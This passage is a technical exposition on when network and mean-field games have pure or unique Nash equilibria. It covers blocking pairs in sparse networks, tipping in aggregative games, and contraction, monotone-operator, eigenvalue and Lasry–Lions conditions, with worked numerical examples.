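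Suppose players choose between two options on a network where everyone is linked to everyone else, and 40% are conformists, 60% are rebels and none are stubborn. In the limit, half the population chooses each option and everyone is indifferent. By a theorem of Pei and colleagues, the finite game has a pure equilibrium if the number of players is odd and none if it is even. With 1,001 players, a split of 501 to 500 is an equilibrium if all the conformists are in the larger group. With 1,000 players, an even split fails because each conformist sees 499 others with the same choice and 500 with the other. Any uneven split also fails, because all the conformists would have to be in the larger group and all the rebels in the smaller one, but there are more rebels than conformists.

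Existence in the limit therefore does not guarantee an exact pure equilibrium at any particular n. But on this network, as in Guilherme Carmona's two-action example, no player can gain more than about 1/n by leaving an even split (with payoffs measured as shares of neighbours), so the even splits form an asymptotic Nash equilibrium in the every-player version.

Carmona and Podczeck show that such failures are exceptional in a smooth setting without a network. Actions vary continuously, payoffs are twice differentiable and depend on a few summary statistics of other people's actions, and best responses never lie at the edge of the permitted set. For all but exceptional continuum games of this kind, finite games that are close enough and have enough players have exact pure equilibria. One reason to want exact equilibria is that approximate ones can be absurd. In one of their examples, n players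 choose numbers between 0 and 1, and everyone receives the average choice. Choosing 1 is always strictly best, but everyone choosing 0 is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/n.

### Blocking pairs in sparse networks

In sparse networks, two players can rule out a pure equilibrium for the whole population. This happens when a conformist and a rebel are linked and all their other neighbours are stubborn and spread evenly over the options. The stubborn neighbours' effects cancel out, so each of the two cares only about the other's choice. If they choose differently, the conformist gains by copying the rebel, and if they choose the same, the rebel gains by changing. The simplest such *blocking pair* has no other neighbours.

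Pei and colleagues prove that the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to zero as the network grows, under three conditions:

- The average of the squared degrees stays bounded.
- The number of links that could join a blocking pair grows at least in proportion to n. Both players on such a link must have at most K neighbours, for some fixed K, and both degrees must be one more than a multiple of the number of options.
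- Each player's type is drawn independently of the network and of the other types, and every type has positive probability, including the stubborn supporters of each option.

The first condition restricts the theorem to sparse networks. Since the degrees on an eligible link are at most K, the link joins a blocking pair with at least some fixed positive probability, so the expected number of blocking pairs grows in proportion to n. Two links join blocking pairs independently unless their neighbourhoods overlap. The bound on squared degrees keeps the number of overlaps proportional to n, so the variance of the number of blocking pairs grows no faster than n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that there are no blocking pairs is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is at most a constant divided by n.

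They also ran simulations with three options on Erdős–Rényi networks and on networks with exponentially distributed degrees. A quarter of the players were conformists, a quarter were rebels, and the rest were stubborn, divided equally among the options. The networks had 100 to 1,500 players and average degrees of 4, 8 or 16, with 20 games for each combination. In each game, players revised their choices one at a time from ten random starting profiles, with up to 100n revisions per start. The share of games in which this process found an equilibrium fell as the networks grew.

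That share is only a lower bound on how often an equilibrium exists, because the search can miss one. The blocking pairs in the theorem are too rare to explain much of the decline. With these shares of types, an Erdős–Rényi network has about one blocking pair per 7,000 players when the average degree is 4, and about one per million when it is 8. In networks of up to 1,500 players, most of the decline must therefore come from larger obstructions or failed searches, and the simulations cannot separate the two.

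In any pure profile, at least one member of each blocking pair could gain a matching or differing neighbour by switching. No player can belong to two blocking pairs, so with an average degree of 4, at least 0.014% of players have a regret of 1 or more. This share does not shrink as n grows, so players in sparse networks of this kind cannot reach even the average version of asymptotic Nash equilibrium without randomising.

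*Connectivity and equilibrium in random games* (Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel, 2011) uses a similar obstruction in games with two actions on Erdős–Rényi graphs. Each player draws an independent random payoff for every combination of their own action and their neighbours' actions. With n players, the expected number of pure equilibria is one on any network, because each of the 2ⁿ profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ. But the chance that at least one exists tends to zero if the average degree stays below about 0.5 log n, unless the network has hardly any links, and approaches 63% if the average degree is above about 2 log n. For a million players these thresholds are roughly 7 and 28 neighbours, and the paper does not settle what happens between them. Payoffs in these games depend on which neighbours act, not just how many, so the reduction to an average does not apply even when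 the network is dense.

### What separates these games, and what randomising adds

A link between a conformist and a rebel rules out a potential function, because every change that helps one hurts the other. Two linked conformists both gain from matching, and two linked rebels both gain from differing, so one number can track both players' interests. A game with only conformists and stubborn players, or only rebels and stubborn players, therefore has a potential function and a pure equilibrium on every undirected network.

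Pei and colleagues extend this to networks with all three types. A pure equilibrium exists if no conformist is linked to a rebel. One also exists if, for some option, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn supporters of that option. All the conformists can then choose that option, whatever the rebels do, and the rebels play a potential game among themselves.

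Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Randomising makes each player's set of choices convex, because any average of two lotteries is another lottery. Expected payoffs are continuous and linear in a player's own probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem applies. In a blocking pair, for example, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each option with equal probability. In the stall game, it is an equilibrium for everyone with at least one neighbour to act with probability 0.3.

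Pradelski and Tarbush mention two common objections to mixed equilibria, that they often predict behaviour poorly and that there is no satisfactory account of how players would come to play them. On a network, players may also want to switch once they have seen the result of the draw. In the stall game, average regret after the draw is about 0.18/√d if everyone has d neighbours, which is 0.018 with 100 neighbours and 0.0018 with 10,000. The profiles that players draw in a dense network are therefore close to equilibrium. But in a blocking pair, one of the two players always wants to switch after the draw, however large the network is.

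## Rising and falling best responses with one aggregate

When all players respond to the same number m, the equation m = Φ(m) has at most one solution if their best responses fall as m rises. If best responses rise with m, the equation may have several solutions, and a small change in incentives can move the whole population from one to another.

### Falling responses

The uniqueness argument has three premises:

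1. Every player responds to the same m.
2. No player's best response rises when m rises.
3. The aggregate never falls when players raise their actions.

If m rises, every action falls or stays the same, and so does the aggregate Φ(m) that the actions produce. The difference m − Φ(m) therefore strictly increases, and a strictly increasing function equals zero at most once. The steepness of the responses doesn't matter, so the linear game has one solution for both β = −0.4 and β = −40. The argument also covers the degree-weighted equation for θ under substitutes, since no player has a negative weight in θ.

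The argument still holds when a player has several best responses to the same m, as long as no best response to a higher m exceeds a best response to a lower one. The stall game meets this condition, so the argument covers it too.

The third premise fails if some players' actions count negatively. Let team A's lead, m, be its average effort minus team B's. A's members always choose 0.5, while B's members try less hard as they fall behind, choosing 0.5 − 2m, cut off at 0 and 1. Nobody's response rises with m, yet leads of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 are all equilibria, because a larger lead for A makes B's members reduce their effort, which increases the lead further.

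Xu and Hajek (2012), in *The Supermarket Game*, apply the uniqueness argument to customers who choose how many checkout queues to inspect before joining the shortest of them. Inspecting more queues takes effort but shortens the wait. If everyone else inspects many queues, the queues are nearly equal in length, and inspecting more of them gains little. Xu and Hajek prove that if customers arrive at no more than about 71% of the rate at which the tills can serve them, a customer's best response falls as others inspect more queues, so there is only one equilibrium.

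In busier shops the best response can rise over part of the range. The calculations still give a single equilibrium at a load of 99%, whatever the inspection cost, but at 99.9% there can be many. Suppose customers can inspect up to 25 queues, and each inspection costs 0.0148 times as much as waiting for one average service. Then everyone inspecting k queues is an equilibrium for each k from 19 to 24.

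In dynamic games, showing that Φ falls can take several steps. *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games* (Huang and Ma, 2019) studies people whose risk level drifts up from 0 towards 1 until they make a costly effort, such as getting vaccinated, that resets it to 0. A given personal risk is worse for them when the population's average risk is higher. A higher average therefore makes people act sooner, which lowers the average, so there is only one equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, people act once their risk reaches 0.485, and the average risk is 0.346. Raising the cost of effort from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the average by about 0.003.

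The unknown can also be a distribution, such as that of capacity across firms. Light and Weintraub (2019), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, prove uniqueness for games in which a firm is less likely to reach a higher capacity when its rivals have more capacity, and more likely to when it has more itself. They also assume that each firm has one optimal strategy and that its initial capacity has no long-run effect.

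The uniqueness proof requires ranking one of two supposed equilibria above the other. This is always possible if firms care about only one number, such as the total capacity that sets the market price. If they care about two numbers, several equilibria may exist, but none can have both numbers higher than another. Xu and Hajek have the same problem when customers differ in how much they mind waiting. They can then show only that stochastic dominance, the ordering used in their proof, cannot rank two different equilibria.

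### One aggregate, many profiles

A unique m need not determine each player's action. In the stall game, everyone is indifferent at m = 0.3, so any 30% of the population may open the stalls.

Differences between players remove most of this freedom. Suppose each owner opens a stall if m is below a personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4. When m is in that range, the share of owners who open is (0.4 − m)/0.2. Setting this share equal to m gives m = 1/3. Owners with limits above 1/3 open, those with lower limits don't, and only a negligible share are indifferent.

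Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, draw the same distinction for games played over time. In one of their examples, a congestion game, the reward for a choice falls as more people make it. The equilibrium distribution of the population over states and actions is then unique, but the equilibrium strategy is unique only if there is a single best response to that distribution. *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria in Large Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints* (2019) shows that, under its convexity assumptions, all equilibria have the same aggregate if costs rise strictly with the aggregate, and the equilibrium itself is unique if individual payoffs are strongly concave.

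### Two groups that respond only to each other

The first premise is the easiest to violate on a network. Let everyone's best response be 1 − 2z, cut off at 0 and 1. In one well-mixed population z equals m, and the only solution is m = 1/3. Now divide the players into two groups and let all links run between the groups, as they might between buyers and sellers. Each group responds to the other group's average:

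m_1 = 1 − 2m_2,
m_2 = 1 − 2m_1,

again with cut-offs at 0 and 1. The pair (1/3, 1/3) still solves the equations, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1). If group 1 chooses 1, group 2's best response is 0, and if group 2 chooses 0, group 1's best response is 1.

Both responses fall, so more activity in group 1 means less in group 2, which means more in group 1. Substituting one equation into the other therefore gives a rising map, which stays at 0 until m_1 reaches 1/4, climbs with a slope of 4 until m_1 reaches 1/2, and then stays at 1. Its fixed points are 0, 1/3 and 1.

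Some mixing between the groups does not destroy the extra equilibria. If a tenth of each player's neighbours belong to the player's own group, the lopsided equilibria become (0.83, 0) and (0, 0.83). They disappear once the share exceeds a quarter. Weaker responses also restore uniqueness. With 1 − 0.9z in place of 1 − 2z, the combined map has a slope of at most 0.81, and the two groups have one equilibrium even if all links run between them. (For networks with many groups, the corresponding conditions involve eigenvalues.)

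Relabelling one group's actions turns this into a game of strategic complements. If group 2 chooses how much to *refrain*, y_2 = 1 − m_2, then group 1's best response is 2y_2 − 1 and group 2's is 2m_1, with the usual cut-offs, and each rises with the other group's action. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) describe this relabelling in *Strategic complementarity in games* for two-player games such as a duopoly in which firms choose quantities.

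Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, shows that if players have two actions, relabelling some players' actions turns substitutes into complements precisely when the network is *bipartite*, meaning that the players can be split into two groups with no links within either group. The relabelled game has the same number of equilibria as the original, so substitutes on a bipartite network are no more likely to give a unique equilibrium than complements are. Triangles, which are common in dense Erdős–Rényi graphs, prevent this because at least two of a triangle's three players must either both have their actions relabelled or both keep their original labels.

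Even a well-mixed finite population violates the first premise slightly, because each player responds to an average that excludes their own action. Suppose every pair is linked and the best response is again 1 − 2z. With two players, there are the same three equilibria as with the two groups. With three players, each one's best response is 1 minus the sum of the other two actions, so any three actions that add up to 1 form an equilibrium. With four or more players, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1/3.

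Vives and Vravosinos give the general condition that each player's response must fall by less than one unit when the sum of the others' actions rises by one. Here the slope is −2/(n − 1), which is above −1 when n exceeds 3. The condition works because it lets us write each player's action as a falling function of the total, including the player's own action, so everyone again responds to the same number.

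A larger population does not always remove the extra equilibria. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium for a certain class of mean field* (2025) describes games that have one equilibrium in the limit but generally have several with finitely many players, some of which never approach the limit equilibrium as the population grows. This cannot happen to the average action in the linear game on a dense Erdős–Rényi graph, because every equilibrium average nearly solves m = Φ(m).

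### When players never reach the equilibrium

Players may never reach an equilibrium even if it is unique. In the well-mixed population with response 1 − 2m, suppose everyone responds in each round to the previous round's average. If everyone starts at 0, they all switch to 1, then back to 0, and so on forever. Starting close to the equilibrium at 1/3 only delays this cycle, because the distance from 1/3 doubles each round until a cut-off at 0 or 1 binds. From 0.3, for example, the average goes to 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0 and then 1.

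This cycle corresponds to the lopsided equilibrium of the two-group game, because players in odd and even rounds respond to each other just as the two groups do. When Φ is continuous and falling, repeated best responses converge from every starting point if and only if the two-group game has no lopsided equilibrium.

The remedy is to move only part of the way in each round:

new m = (1 − w) × old m + w × Φ(old m).

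Starting from 0 with w = 1/2, the average moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.344, and its distance from 1/3 halves each time. The rule describes a population in which a random half of the players revise their actions in each round and the others keep theirs. If more than two thirds revise at once, the average overshoots too far and the cycling returns. A steeper response requires a smaller w for convergence.

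In *fictitious play*, players respond to the average of all past rounds, so there is no w to choose. The latest response has a weight of 1/k in round k, so the steps shrink, but slowly enough to cover any distance. With one aggregate and a falling response, each step points towards the solution, so the average converges however steep the response is. In the stall game the running average settles at 0.3, although in every round either all the owners want to open or none do. *Machine Learning Methods for Large Population Games with Applications in Operations Research* (2024) identifies such ties between actions as the main obstacle to convergence of the strategies themselves.

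With more than one aggregate, convergence needs further conditions. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022) explains that plain iteration converges if the map is a strict contraction, while fictitious play converges in a broader class of games, including some with a potential function. The proof in *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2015) relies on the potential having a lower bound. If players' average regret in round k is r_k, a potential for costs falls by about r_k/k in that round, so the sum of all the r_k/k must be finite. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, regret cannot stay above any positive level. Without such structure, fictitious play can fail to converge even with two players, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 (cited in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, 2019).

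*Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014) also proves that averaging with a fixed weight converges if the map never moves two points further apart. It proves convergence for averaging with shrinking weights under a weaker condition.

However, averaging does not bring m_1 and m_2 together. If half of each group revises in every round, any small difference between them grows by 50% per round, and the population drifts to (1, 0) or (0, 1). Only exactly equal starting values lead to (1/3, 1/3).

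### Rising responses

With rising responses, two runs of the best-response process show how far apart the equilibria can be. Start with m = 0. The response Φ(0) is at least 0, and since Φ never decreases, Φ(Φ(0)) is at least Φ(0), and so on. The sequence climbs and has a limit, which is a solution if Φ is continuous. It is also the *least* solution. Any solution m is at least 0, so applying Φ to both sides shows that m is at least Φ(0), and repeating this shows that m is at least as large as every term of the sequence. Starting from 1 instead gives a falling sequence that leads to the *greatest* solution. (Tarski's theorem guarantees that both exist even if Φ jumps.)

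If the two runs meet, the equilibrium is unique. Any other run stays between these two, so the process reaches the equilibrium from every starting point. Vives and Vravosinos add that players can then find the equilibrium by reasoning alone. Each player first rules out actions that are never worthwhile, then those that are not worthwhile once everyone has ruled out the first set, and so on until one action remains for each player.

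Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, obtain a similar result with less sophisticated players. In their games, which include investment in computer security, players observe the population's current state and act as if it were permanent. Play converges to the lowest equilibrium in which strategies rise with a player's own state if everyone starts in the lowest possible state, and to the highest such equilibrium if everyone starts in the highest.

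The least and greatest solutions do not determine how many others lie between them. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that a coordination game on a network can have exponentially many equilibria, although the least and the greatest are still simple to find.

### Conditions for a single solution

If the slope of Φ stays below 1, m − Φ(m) still strictly increases, so m = Φ(m) has at most one solution. This condition includes the falling case, where the slope is never positive, and it also allows some players' responses to rise while others' fall.

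In the linear game, the slope of Φ is β times the share of players whose action is strictly between 0 and 1, since the others don't react to small changes. The solution is therefore unique for every β below 1, and it can be unique for larger β if players differ enough. For example, if β = 1.5 and every player has a = −0.25, then 0, 0.5 and 1 are all solutions. If a is instead spread evenly between −1.25 and 0.75, its mean is the same. But at most half the players ever have an action strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope is at most 0.75 and 0.5 is the only solution.

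A second condition allows slopes above 1. If Φ is concave and Φ(0) is positive, then Φ(m) = m has at most one solution. The gap Φ(m) − m is also concave, and it is positive at 0. If the gap were zero at two points a and b, with 0 < a < b, concavity would keep it on or above the straight line from its value at 0 to its value at b. That line is positive at a, so the gap would be positive there too, contradicting the assumption that it is zero at a.

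For example, Φ(m) = 0.05 + 0.9√m is extremely steep near 0, but m = Φ(m) has only one solution, at about 0.91. Without the 0.05, both 0 and 0.81 are solutions. The solution at 0 is unstable, because iterating Φ from any positive value converges to 0.81.

### Tipping

An S-shaped Φ satisfies neither condition if it is steep enough. Suppose players act once m exceeds their personal threshold, and the thresholds follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution around 1/2. The share who act is then

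Φ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−κ(m − 1/2))),

where a larger κ means that players' thresholds are more alike. The slope of this function is κΦ(m)(1 − Φ(m)), which is never more than κ/4. With κ = 3 it is at most 0.75, and m = 0.5 is the only solution. With κ = 8 it reaches 2 in the middle, and there are three solutions, at about 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979.

The middle solution is a *tipping point*. If the average starts at 0.49, it falls to 0.48, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.35 in the first four rounds and is close to 0.021 after ten. If it starts at 0.51, it approaches 0.979 just as fast. In general, small disturbances grow around a solution where the slope exceeds 1 and die out where the slope lies between −1 and 1.

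Incentives can also tip a population. The typical threshold is now c instead of 1/2, and a subsidy for acting would lower c. The table gives the average action that repeated best responses lead to.

| Typical threshold c | κ = 3, any start | κ = 8, nobody acts at first | κ = 8, everybody acts at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| 0.45 | 0.636 | 0.035 | 0.987 |
| 0.40 | 0.728 | 0.063 | 0.991 |
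| 0.37 | 0.767 | 0.115 | 0.993 |
| 0.36 | 0.778 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

Each reduction in c has a moderate effect when κ = 3, but when κ = 8 the first reductions have little effect, and then a further reduction of 0.01 takes the population from 11.5% to over 99%. The low solution disappears at c ≈ 0.367, where it meets the tipping point and Φ just touches the diagonal. The change also takes time to appear. At c = 0.36, a population that starts from 0 is still below 0.2 after 14 rounds but above 0.95 eight rounds later.

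A temporary subsidy can change behaviour permanently, because the high solution still exists after the subsidy ends unless c rises above about 0.633.

### Which equilibrium to expect

If there are several solutions, the fixed-point equation alone does not determine which one players will reach. One way to choose among them is by where the population starts. With κ = 8 and c = 0.5, a new product that nobody owns would end up near 2%, while an established habit would stay near 98%. The middle solution is a poor prediction, because any disturbance moves the population away from it. When c falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the low and high solutions rise but the middle one falls to about 0.40. The middle solution is a tipping point, and when incentives are stronger, a smaller initial share of adopters is enough to pass it.

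Players might also agree on the equilibrium that is best for them. According to Vives and Vravosinos, if everyone benefits when others do more, the greatest equilibrium gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium. But a large population may have no way to coordinate a switch to it, and no player gains by switching alone.

In the theory of *global games*, a little uncertainty selects one equilibrium from several. Suppose identical players gain m − c from acting, where m is the share who act. If they all know c and it lies between 0 and 1, everyone acting and nobody acting are both equilibria. Now suppose each player sees c with a small private error and acts if the value they see is below some cut-off. A player who sees exactly the cut-off cannot tell how many others saw a lower value, and so treats every m from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Their expected gain is then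 1/2 − c, which must be zero at the cut-off. As the errors shrink, everyone therefore acts if c is below 1/2, and nobody acts if it is above.

This method does not work in every game. For two players, *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) ties its success to *better-response cycles*, in which the players take turns making moves that benefit the mover and end up where they began. The argument also does not apply if c is public knowledge, and the population's history may then decide the outcome.

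## Uniqueness when players face different aggregates

Falling best responses guarantee a unique equilibrium when all players face the same aggregate, but not when they face different ones. The two-group game, where each group responds only to the other with 1 − 2z, has three equilibria. On a general network every player may face a different average, so uniqueness has to come from some other property of the game. Most proofs use one of three properties: the best-response map is a contraction, the players' marginal costs form a monotone operator, or costs satisfy a crowding condition named after Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions. None of these is equivalent to best responses rising or falling.

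### Contraction

A map is a contraction if it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. Two fixed points can't get closer, because neither moves, so a contraction has at most one. If the best-response map is a contraction, repeated best responses lead to its fixed point from any starting profile.

A neighbour average never changes by more than the largest change in any one action. The best-response map of the linear game is therefore a contraction on every network when β lies between −1 and 1, whether the game has complements or substitutes. (On sparse networks, contraction also limits how far a player's influence reaches.)

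This argument measures the distance between two profiles by the largest change in any one action. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) compares this with the Euclidean distance. The first measure leads to a limit on the total influence that any one player receives, and the second to a limit on the spectral norm of the interaction matrix. If influence is symmetric, the spectral norm is at most the largest total influence on any player, so the second condition is no harder to meet. On directed networks it can be much harder. Suppose 100 followers watch one trendsetter, who watches nobody. Each follower receives a total influence of 1, but the spectral norm is √100 = 10, so the first condition allows any |β| below 1 and the second only |β| below 0.1. The equilibrium is actually unique for every β, because the trendsetter's action doesn't depend on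 the followers, and each follower responds only to the trendsetter.

The contraction argument also applies to best responses that rise over part of the range and fall over the rest. Parise and Ozdaglar's example is a race in which players work harder when their rivals are close behind, but become discouraged when their rivals work too hard. The best response is 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5, which rises until z reaches 2.5. For z between 1 and 5, its slope is at most 5γ in absolute value, so the equilibrium is unique if γ is below 0.2. With two players, Parise and Ozdaglar find that the equilibrium stays unique until γ reaches about 0.487. Above that, there are two more equilibria, each with one player working hard and the other doing little.

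The contraction condition fails while the equilibrium is still unique, because it uses the steepest slope of the best response anywhere, even where there is no equilibrium. At γ = 0.487 both players choose about 3.53 in the symmetric equilibrium, and the slope there is −1. For larger γ the slope is steeper, so if one player does slightly more, the other cuts back by more than that, and their actions move further apart.

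### A monotone operator

The contraction condition fails for the response 1 − 2z, even though the equilibrium is unique when four or more players are all linked to one another. To cover such cases, we need a condition that treats responses that decrease steeply in the aggregate differently from those that increase steeply.

Treat payoffs as negative costs, and let F_i(x) be the rate at which player i's cost rises with x_i when the profile is x. In the linear game, F_i(x) = x_i − a_i − βz_i, the amount by which the action exceeds its target. The operator F turns a profile into the list of these n marginal costs. It is *strongly monotone* if there is some α > 0 such that, for every two profiles x and y,

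Σ (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≥ α Σ (x_i − y_i)².

Roughly, when the population moves from y to x, marginal costs rise for players who now do more and fall for those who now do less, which discourages the move. Only the sum over players has to be positive, so some players can be exceptions.

Tangpi and Touzi (2025) give a short proof of uniqueness for general games in *Particle System Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Large Games*. Suppose each player may choose any action in some interval, and x and y are both equilibria.

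1. In x, player i can't reduce cost by moving from x_i towards y_i, so F_i(x)(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0.
2. In y, player i can't reduce cost by moving towards x_i, so F_i(y)(x_i − y_i) ≥ 0.
3. Adding the two gives (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≤ 0 for every player. The sum over players is then at most zero, but strong monotonicity makes it at least α Σ (x_i − y_i)². Hence x = y.

Summing the first inequality over all players shows that an equilibrium x satisfies the *variational inequality* Σ F_i(x)(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0 for every permitted profile y. If each player's cost is convex in their own action, the solutions of this inequality are exactly the Nash equilibria. Parise and Ozdaglar use this equivalence to apply the large existing theory of variational inequalities. One of its results is that if the operator F is strongly monotone, exactly one equilibrium exists, even if actions have no upper limit.

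The condition depends little on whether responses rise or fall. Two linked players with the rising response 0.5z satisfy it, but two with the falling response 1 − 2z don't. In the second pair, if one player does 0.1 more and the other 0.1 less, the first player's marginal cost changes by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the other's by +0.1. These changes encourage both players to go further in the direction they have already taken.

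The proof also works under a weaker condition. In step 3 the product is at most zero for every player, so one player with a positive product is enough for a contradiction. An operator is a *P-function* if there is such a player for any two different profiles. We can also give players different positive weights before adding up their products. Parise and Ozdaglar describe ten players, all linked, who respond to the sum of the others' actions. Nine of them reduce their action by 0.1 for each extra unit of that sum, and the tenth reduces it by 0.9. The operator isn't monotone, but if we divide each player's product by that player's response strength, the products add up to a positive number and the equilibrium is unique.

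Weights also help with trendsetters. If a trendsetter has five followers who each respond at strength 0.9, the best-response map is a contraction, but the unweighted operator just fails to be monotone. Giving the trendsetter's product a weight of 1.02 makes the operator monotone. So on directed networks, neither contraction nor monotonicity implies the other without weights.

### Eigenvalues in the linear game

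For the linear game with a symmetric interaction matrix, the monotone-operator condition comes down to a check on eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of changes v that the matrix returns multiplied by a number λ, its eigenvalue. If two profiles differ by v, the players' aggregates differ by λv and their marginal costs by v − βλv. The sum in the definition is then (1 − βλ) Σ v_i². Any difference between two profiles is a mixture of such patterns at right angles to one another, so F is strongly monotone exactly when

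1 − βλ > 0 for every eigenvalue λ,

and the best α is the smallest of these numbers.

The matrix that averages over neighbours is not symmetric in general. A player with two neighbours gives each a weight of 1/2, but a neighbour who has eight gives back only 1/8. If we weight each player's product by degree, both numbers become 1 and the argument works on any undirected network. Parise and Ozdaglar state a general rule for when this kind of rescaling works. The eigenvalues of the averaging matrix all lie between −1 and 1, and the eigenvalue 1 corresponds to all players changing by the same amount.

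Under complements, βλ is largest at the largest eigenvalue. With neighbour averages that eigenvalue is 1, so the condition is β < 1. Under substitutes, β is negative, so βλ is largest at the most negative eigenvalue. Parise and Ozdaglar note that economists had studied the two cases separately, using different methods, and had identified different features of the network as relevant.

When n players are all linked, the lowest eigenvalue is −1/(n − 1). For the response 1 − 2z, the smallest value of 1 − βλ is 1 − 2/(n − 1), which is positive when n ≥ 4. If players responded to the sum of the others' actions, the largest eigenvalue would be n − 1 and the lowest would be −1. To keep 1 − βλ positive, complements would then have to weaken as n grew, while substitutes could keep any strength below 1.

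With the response 1 − 2z, the two-group game fails the condition 1 − βλ > 0 because its lowest eigenvalue is −1, which makes 1 − βλ equal to −1. This eigenvalue corresponds to one group doing more and the other less, so that each player's neighbour average moves in the opposite direction to the player's own action. With 1 − 0.9z, the value is 0.1 and the condition holds. If a share s of each player's neighbours belongs to the player's own group, the eigenvalue rises to 2s − 1. The condition for 1 − 2z then becomes 4s − 1 > 0, so the lopsided equilibria disappear once s exceeds a quarter.

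The same condition applies to graphons, with the integral operator W in place of the matrix. On the street graphon the eigenvalues are 1/π², 1/(4π²), 1/(9π²) and so on. The condition is therefore β < π² for complements, and it always holds for substitutes because no eigenvalue is negative. In the school with two groups and mostly in-group friendships, the eigenvalues for neighbour averages are 1 and 0.69, so substitutes of any strength again give one solution in the limit. Under substitutes, homophily makes multiple equilibria less likely, while a network of buyers and sellers makes them more likely.

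The number α also limits how far the equilibrium can move when the a_i change. The root-mean-square change in equilibrium actions is at most 1/α times the root-mean-square change in the a_i (with players weighted by degree if degrees differ). With complements and β = 0.99, α is 0.01, so a small change in tastes may produce a change in behaviour a hundred times as large. Parise and Ozdaglar prove a bound of this type for non-linear games too.

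When responses are curved, the steepest slope replaces |β| in the condition, provided all responses fall and own costs are quadratic. The condition also extends to players who choose several actions at once. Such a game may be neither "rising" nor "falling", since a friend's drug use, for example, might raise someone's own drug use and lower their effort at school. In Parise and Ozdaglar's version with two activities, an extra unit of one changes the marginal cost of the other by c, and neighbours affect each activity separately. The limit on βλ then falls from 1 to 1 − |c|.

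### When the eigenvalue condition fails

Like the stall game, the linear game has a potential function on every undirected network:

Q(x) = Σ d_i(a_i x_i − x_i²/2) + β × (sum of x_i x_j over all links).

The slope of Q in x_i is d_i times the amount by which player i's target exceeds x_i. If 1 − βλ is positive for every λ, Q is strictly concave, and its only maximum is the equilibrium.

If 1 − βλ is negative for some λ, Q curves upwards along the corresponding pattern. A profile with every action strictly between 0 and 1 then can't maximize Q, because some small move along that pattern would increase it. Q has a maximum on the set of permitted profiles, and any profile that attains it is an equilibrium, so at least one equilibrium has a player at 0 or 1. If there is also an equilibrium with every action strictly between 0 and 1, the game has at least two equilibria.

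The eigenvalue condition is still not necessary for uniqueness, because the equilibrium with players at their bounds is sometimes the only one, as in the limit for a well-mixed population with β = 1.5 and widely spread a.

Under complements, the borderline case can have many equilibria. If all players are linked and a = 0 and β = 1, everyone wants to match the average exactly, so any common action is an equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar use this game to show that a condition on the lowest eigenvalue alone can't guarantee uniqueness. Here 1 − βλ is positive at the lowest eigenvalue but zero at the largest.

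### Lasry–Lions and displacement monotonicity

In mean-field games the unknown is a distribution m of actions across the population. Let V(x, m) be the cost of action x when the distribution is m. The cost is *Lasry–Lions monotone* if, for any two distributions m and m′,

∫ [V(x, m) − V(x, m′)] (m − m′)(dx) ≥ 0,

and strictly so if the integral is positive whenever m and m′ differ. When people move from some actions to others, the actions they move to must become more expensive relative to those they left. Crowding does this. In the stall game, opening a stall costs m − 0.3, where m is the share of owners who open, and staying out costs nothing. The integral is then (m − m′)², so the game satisfies the strict version. The marginal cost F doesn't even exist here, because owners can't open a fraction of a stall.

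The uniqueness proof resembles the one for monotone operators. If m is an equilibrium, every player's action minimizes V given m, so the average of V(x, m) over m is no higher than its average over m′. If m′ is also an equilibrium, the same holds with m and m′ swapped. Adding the two inequalities shows that the integral is at most zero, which the strict version of the condition rules out unless m = m′.

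For the linear game with identical players and one aggregate, any part of the cost that doesn't depend on the population cancels, and the integral equals −β times the squared difference between the two means. The Lasry–Lions condition requires the integral to be nonnegative, so in this game it holds exactly when β ≤ 0, meaning that best responses do not rise with the aggregate. It fails whenever actions are complements (β > 0), even at β = 0.1, where the equilibrium is unique.

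*Displacement monotonicity* compares marginal costs instead of costs. Match every person in m with one in m′, in any way at all. For each pair, multiply the difference in marginal costs by the difference in actions. The average over all pairs must be at least zero, which is the monotone-operator condition restated for distributions. In the linear game this average is

(mean squared difference within pairs) − β × (difference between the means)².

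The mean of squares is at least the square of the mean, so the expression is positive for every β below 1 unless the pairs are identical. The condition holds for all substitutes and for moderate complements.

Tangpi and Touzi prove that the strict version of either condition makes the mean-field equilibrium unique, and note that in general neither implies the other. Complements with β = 0.5 satisfy displacement monotonicity but not Lasry–Lions. Lasry–Lions can hold without displacement monotonicity if people prefer extremes, meaning that a middling action has a higher cost than either end. Such private costs do not affect the Lasry–Lions integral, but displacement monotonicity requires the cost to be convex in a player's own action. When it is convex, the Lasry–Lions condition implies displacement monotonicity, by a result that Tangpi and Touzi cite.

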